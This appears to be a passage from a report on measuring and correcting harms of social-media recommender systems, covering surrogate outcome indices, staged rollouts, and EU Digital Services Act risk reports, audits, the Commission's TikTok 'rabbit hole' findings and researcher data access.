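*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. Assignment in the new experiment must be as good as random. Under *surrogacy*, once we know someone's early behaviour and background, also knowing which ranking they had does not help predict their late outcome. Under *comparability*, the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that comparability assumes the same relationship holds across data that may vary greatly.

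A new ranking can break the link between a surrogate and the long-term outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a town wants its residents to know more about local affairs in six months' time, and uses daily minutes of local news as the surrogate. In past data, quiz scores average 50 + 0.5 × minutes. A new ranking raises viewing from 10 to 14 minutes, so the index predicts that the average score will rise from 55 to 57. But the new ranking replaces reports on the council with videos of car crashes, and under it scores average only 50 + 0.2 × minutes. The average score therefore falls by 2.2 points, to 52.8. Surrogacy has failed because two people who both watch 14 minutes now have different expected quiz scores if they see different rankings. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

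Sigerson and colleagues describe how a company can cause this failure itself. If users who are active on day seven tend to stay, a team may send everyone a notification that day. Activity rises, but it no longer predicts who will stay. A permanent ranking change is also a problem because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. The usual confidence intervals don't account for the risk that these assumptions are wrong, so an estimate can look very precise and still have the wrong sign.

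Most participants preferred to use past long-run experiments to learn how early measures relate to long-run outcomes, because ordinary records mix that relationship with other differences between people. Someone with more free time is likely to be more active both now and next year. But to learn the relationship this way, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in its index, and many have too few. Even a few experiments can still show whether an index predicts well. Participants also found that it is often hard to find a better predictor than the early effect on the outcome itself. A community that cares about residents' knowledge could start by giving them the quiz after two weeks.

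### Rolling out a correction and taking it back

A correction that passes a small trial can fail at full scale, once the recommender, producers and users' friends have adapted to it. An operator can look for these effects by releasing the correction in stages. The shares and durations below are illustrative.

| Stage | Who gets the correction | Duration | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | A random 1% of users | 2 months | Technical faults, early harm, people's own responses |
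| Regions | 20 of 40 regions, chosen at random | 6 months | Shared learning, influence between friends, changes in what producers post |
| General release | Everyone except a random 1% | 2 years | Slow changes in beliefs, well-being and the accounts people follow |

At every stage, monitors should track the community's indicator and the number of departures for each group, and regularly sample what producers publish. Bauer and colleagues point out that services seldom track the users whom bad recommendations drive away.

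Operators also need to monitor the correction, because later updates to the recommender may cancel it out. If an operator gives local news a fixed ranking bonus but few people click on those stories, later updates will predict even less engagement with local news, until the bonus no longer lifts it into the feed. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting a target for exposure over weeks or months instead. Software tracks progress towards the target and adjusts each ranking to meet it with the smallest loss of engagement.

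For example, a target of 300,000 views of local news in 30 days requires 10,000 a day. If the total after ten days is only 80,000, the software has to aim for 11,000 a day for the remaining 20 days. This keeps the size of the correction steady while the model changes. The researchers tested the method on synthetic and real-world datasets. The target covers only what people see, so a feed could meet it without making residents better informed.

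The final holdback group raises an ethical problem, because its members go without a correction that may be helping everyone else. Withholding a change meant to make news more varied is easier to defend than withholding one that reduces exposure to videos about self-harm. In the latter case, the operator should release the correction to the holdback group as soon as the benefit is clear.

Switching the correction off does not undo all its effects, because by then the model has trained on data that the correction produced, people have followed new accounts, and producers have changed what they make. Before each stage, the operator should save a copy of the model and start labelling the data collected under the correction, so that engineers can later retrain the model without those data. Restoring the saved copy alone would also discard everything the system had since learned about new users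 and posts.

If the harm is severe, the operator should withdraw the correction everywhere at once. Otherwise, it can first withdraw the correction from a random half of the treated regions to see whether the harm fades there. It should keep measuring until those regions match the ones that never had the correction. In the sleep-reminder experiment, eight weeks of measurement would not have been long enough.

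## Risk reports, independent audits and data access under European law

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from researchers who worked without an operator's cooperation or from operators that agreed to help. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to assess their effects every year, act on what they find, and give auditors and researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

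Companies have responded with long lists of risks and countermeasures, but rarely with evidence that the countermeasures work. The Commission's case against TikTok is largely about this lack of evidence.

### The yearly cycle

The Act lists four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. A company must consider how the design, functioning and use of its service, including its ranking, contribute to each.

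| Article | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 34 | The company assesses its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | The company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found |
| 37 | An independent organisation audits the company every year, at the company's expense |
| 40 | The company gives qualified researchers access to data |

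The company must also publish its risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the auditor's recommendations. This cycle is slow compared with how quickly the systems change. TikTok's 2025 report came out that November with figures ending in March. X changed the weight of a like in its ranking between August and December 2026. The duty to assess new features in advance helps only if a company treats a ranking change as a new feature.

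The rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. For its latest overview, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which the Commission and national regulators coordinate, used reports from 23 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. The platforms include Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia, Booking.com and Pornhub.

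Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. The Act has no category for large AI services, but ChatGPT now includes search functions, according to the conference talk that Bruns summarised. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so ChatGPT's begin around the end of 2026.

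OpenAI will have to assess some unfamiliar risks, such as ChatGPT citing sites that pose as local news. NPR found such citations in about half of ChatGPT's test answers about competitive races for the US House of Representatives, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The audit of Reddit Answers suggests that OpenAI should ask each test question several times, because the sources behind a generated answer can change within hours.

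The Board's overviews do not fill the gap in evidence. In the second overview, dated 1 July 2026, the Board declines to judge whether any company complies or to call any measure good practice. That overview covers risks, not harms that have occurred. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically. Until it does, the overviews will not show whether feeds did more harm this year than last.

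### TikTok's "concentrated content"

TikTok uses the term "concentrated content" for similar videos that may do harm when a person sees them repeatedly. In its 2025 risk report, the company acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may damage well-being even when no video breaks its rules.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how TikTok rated the risk of rabbit holes. The company gave a single set of ratings, for minors and adults together, to all "online engagement risks", a category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges.

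| | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before mitigation | Medium-High |
| Risk after mitigation | Medium |

A combined rating can hide a problem. If screen-time tools improved while feeds became more repetitive, the overall risk might still fall from Medium-High to Medium. Isola also notes that TikTok gives little information about what people see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

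TikTok's main countermeasure is *dispersion*, in which software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, such as extreme dieting. The company does not disclose how much repetition it allows and says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". If the rule only barred showing two dieting videos in a row, someone who watches 400 videos a day could still see 200 about dieting.

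According to the report, between July 2024 and March 2025 TikTok removed 20,766 user-reported videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities. These figures don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break TikTok's rules.

TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, point out that this number does not show whether the tool is effective. It counts people who tried the filter, not how many needed it or what they saw afterwards. Someone who blocks one dieting hashtag may still see very similar videos under another.

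Even the total number of dieting videos shown would not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 400 videos a day, and 8,000 of those 400,000 views are of videos about extreme dieting:

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| People who see any dieting videos | 1,000 | 25 |
| Dieting videos per affected person | 8 | 320 |
| Share of each affected person's feed | 2% | 80% |
| Share of all views | 2% | 2% |

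The risk TikTok describes arises in the second case, but the platform-wide figure is the same in both cases. Only a per-person count would distinguish them.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). It concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it.

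In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports more detail that officials gave journalists. Investigators obtained internal documents and data. They also studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and design specialists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including videos from the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

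The Commission thinks dispersion does too little to reduce repetition. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It attributes this to TikTok's ranking, which gives viewing time priority over a person's stated wish to see less of something. Someone who cannot look away from a distressing video may therefore be shown more like it, even after asking for fewer.

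The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture and commitment to safety.

The Commission's finding is preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the Board before deciding whether TikTok broke the law, whether to fine it, and what it must change. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the fifth such finding against the company. The German campaign group complains that TikTok has so far escaped far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission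 could already intervene.

The finding about risk assessment is easier to support, because anyone can check TikTok's 2025 report for a measure of repeated exposure. The finding about countermeasures depends on tests that the Commission keeps secret so that platforms cannot game them. Secrecy is sensible for continued monitoring, but outsiders can't tell how many accounts the investigators used or what they compared them with. At 400 videos a day, 20,000 videos would be only 50 days of one person's viewing. TikTok's internal data may be stronger evidence, and the company will be able to challenge it.

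The proposed remedy also needs testing, because explicit preferences are not always safer. Stray and colleagues give the example of a person with an eating disorder who requests dieting videos. The Commission's more general idea has already influenced a legislative proposal. Martin reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from using engagement as their only basis for choosing what to recommend to children.

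### What measurement would settle the question

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10 per cent of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of a sealed company document about this holdback group. The company reportedly wanted to learn whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement. Comparing the two groups could also have shown whether the change reduced repetition.

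The holdback group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. About 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the company's rules, and almost 10 per cent did break them. One case cannot establish what the feed contributed to his death. But the review shows that TikTok can measure exposure for individual users, and that counting only rule-breaking videos would have missed about 5,500 videos with these themes.

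*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two US senators asked TikTok in August 2026 why it had included minors in such tests. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest significantly in safety.

New York's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok also experimented on a user control. In 2023, the company allegedly gave thousands of people who tried to reset their recommendations a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that TikTok compared them with people who got the working tool, to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed. TikTok has broadly denied the allegations and says that it regularly tests features, as most companies do.

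A placebo group is a good way to find out whether a user control does more than make people feel in control, but these people had asked for help and had not agreed to a test. According to the lawsuit, a product manager objected internally that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to offer transparency and control.

A better trial would randomly assign consenting adults to the present ranking, one with stronger dispersion, or one that ignores viewing time. Researchers would record what share of each person's videos in a week were on one sensitive theme, and compare how many people in each group exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a quarter of the feed.

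Suppose 2 per cent of people exceed the limit under the present ranking and 1 per cent under an alternative. By the earlier survey formula, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect this difference. If heavily concentrated feeds were equally common under all three rankings, TikTok could reasonably argue that the Commission's proposed changes would not help. If they were half as common when the ranking ignored viewing time, it would be hard to argue that the present measures are sufficient.

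Whether fewer concentrated feeds would make people feel better is a separate question, and a trial's ability to detect an improvement depends largely on who takes part. Suppose a concentrated feed lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, and the new ranking ends the concentration for half of those affected. Across all users, only 1 per cent benefit, so average well-being rises by 0.003 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 1.8 million people in each group. Among people whose feeds are already concentrated, the average rises by 0.15, and the trial would need about 700 in each group.

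These participants would be unusually vulnerable, so the trial should last weeks, not a year, and have a strict stopping rule. Researchers could not assume that the results apply to minors. But the Commission doesn't need to wait for such proof of harm, since the Act requires companies to assess foreseeable risks and take effective measures against them.

### What the 2026 reports and audits contain

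Companies began publishing their next round of reports in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) used an AI research tool to search those available by 1 December. They caution that the tool matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different terms.

Child safety is the main subject. Most companies now compare their practices with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added two risks: use by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime.

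Generative AI now appears throughout the reports, whereas in 2025 most companies treated it as an emerging threat. Google added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. It mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating whether X's own Grok generated such images.

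TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. If the true total were 80 million, TikTok would have labelled nearly all of it, but if it were 750 million, only about a tenth. Neither this figure nor the count of people who used keyword filters can be interpreted without a total.

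The audits can be tougher than the companies' own assessments. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, the auditor Pornhub pays, publicly rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The previous year's negative audit had not been enough to change Pornhub's policy.

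This kind of audit also differs from the outside audits described earlier. FTI Consulting judged whether Pornhub had met a legal duty. Finding out how often children reach the site would require a separate test, for instance with automated accounts or donated recordings.

### Companies marking their own work

The law firm Slaughter and May argues that Articles 34 and 35 "rely on self-incrimination". A company has to explain why its service is dangerous and what it is doing to address the danger. The Commission then decides whether that is enough. The firm suggests that one might expect the law or official guidance to define the relevant risks clearly.

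This gives a company a reason to be vague. If TikTok had reported that 2 per cent of its users received heavily concentrated feeds, the Commission could have used that figure against it. A rating of "Medium" is much safer. The self-assessment is still useful to a regulator, because TikTok could hardly deny knowing about a risk it had named in its own report.

Chapman and Steinberg compared the companies' European reports with internal documents from US lawsuits and found that TikTok and Meta had measured much more than they disclosed. TikTok, for example, knew that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m., and classed more than six hours of use a day as "objective harmful usage". Many safety tools had adoption rates below 2 per cent among minors, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break.

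The documents also suggest why some tools had little effect. According to court filings, TikTok's leaders would accept screen-time tools for minors and excessive users only if time on the app fell by no more than 5 per cent. The most active tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on TikTok, and a 5 per cent cut from 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. A risk report that lists the screen-time tool but not the limit omits the most informative fact about it.

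These documents are not a neutral sample, because most of those released so far support the plaintiffs and the companies have not yet had a full chance to reply. Many are also undated or concern only the United States. Some figures look wrong. One expert report states that nearly 9 million minors, or 13 per cent of TikTok's American users under 18, spent more than 3.5 hours a day on the app. That would imply about 69 million users under 18, close to the total number of Americans that age.

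Repeated reports don't necessarily lead to improvement. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds of reports in how companies dealt with risks to public debate and elections.

The Commission made a similar criticism in its preliminary finding of 3 December 2026 about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind its advertisements, among other measures. In this case the annual reports were useful because they gave the regulator a four-year record to compare with events.

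Another dispute with Meta ended when the European Commission accepted the company's commitments to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Easier reporting will probably increase the number of reports, even if the amount of illegal content stays the same. Anyone who uses user reports as an indicator should therefore treat the change as a break in the data series.

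The Act has also led to final penalties, including a €550 million fine for the marketplace AliExpress over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. But communities can't tell from a fine whether a feed has improved. For them to judge that, companies would have to publish the same measures of exposure every year, using definitions that the companies do not choose alone.

### Public and non-public data

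Article 40 offers two routes for checking companies' claims independently. Katrin Weller of GESIS described both in the September 2026 talk that Bruns reported.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible, such as public posts and their like counts | Non-public, such as what the system showed people or the results of internal tests |
| Who handles the request | The platform | The national regulator where the platform is established, most often Ireland's |
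| Main difficulty | Platforms disagree about what is public and apply different procedures | Researchers must meet many conditions and may not know what data exist |

Researchers can use the first route to see what people post about dieting, but not how often those posts appear in one teenager's feed. Studying concentrated content therefore depends mainly on the second route. By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no requests under Article 40(4).

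The conditions for access explain part of the delay. Researchers must work at an academic institution, be free of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU. They must also show that they cannot get the data another way, write plans for managing and protecting it, and meet international security standards. They need a separate application for each platform, so someone comparing TikTok, Instagram and YouTube has to do much of this work three times. Regulators may send questions back several times before they consider approval.

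Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. GESIS planned to launch a monitor of the catalogues, and it advises researchers on their data access requests.

Platforms objected to Article 40 on privacy grounds. They argued that their data were highly sensitive, that researchers might handle them negligently, and that researchers should be accountable for any misuse. Weller pointed out in a talk that the same companies regularly sell such data. That makes the companies look inconsistent, but it doesn't remove the risk to users. Secure access like the National Internet Observatory's is a better answer to the platforms' objection.

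Access to public data has also caused disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to give researchers proper access to public data. In December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms prohibited them from collecting public data automatically, and the Commission gave the company 90 working days to submit a plan to fix this. Any plan of this kind needs indicators such as the share of applications approved, the typical wait, and whether the data match what people see on the site.

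Researchers have asked for historical data and the results of platforms' A/B tests. The American lawsuits make such requests easier to write because they identify particular experiments. A researcher could ask TikTok for every test of dispersion on EU users and, by age band, the number of people in each test group whose feeds exceeded a given level of repetition. The table would not include anyone's viewing history, so the privacy objection would be weak. TikTok might still object that the table would expose trade secrets. The Act allows companies to ask for changes to a request on that ground, and the Irish regulator would then have to decide.
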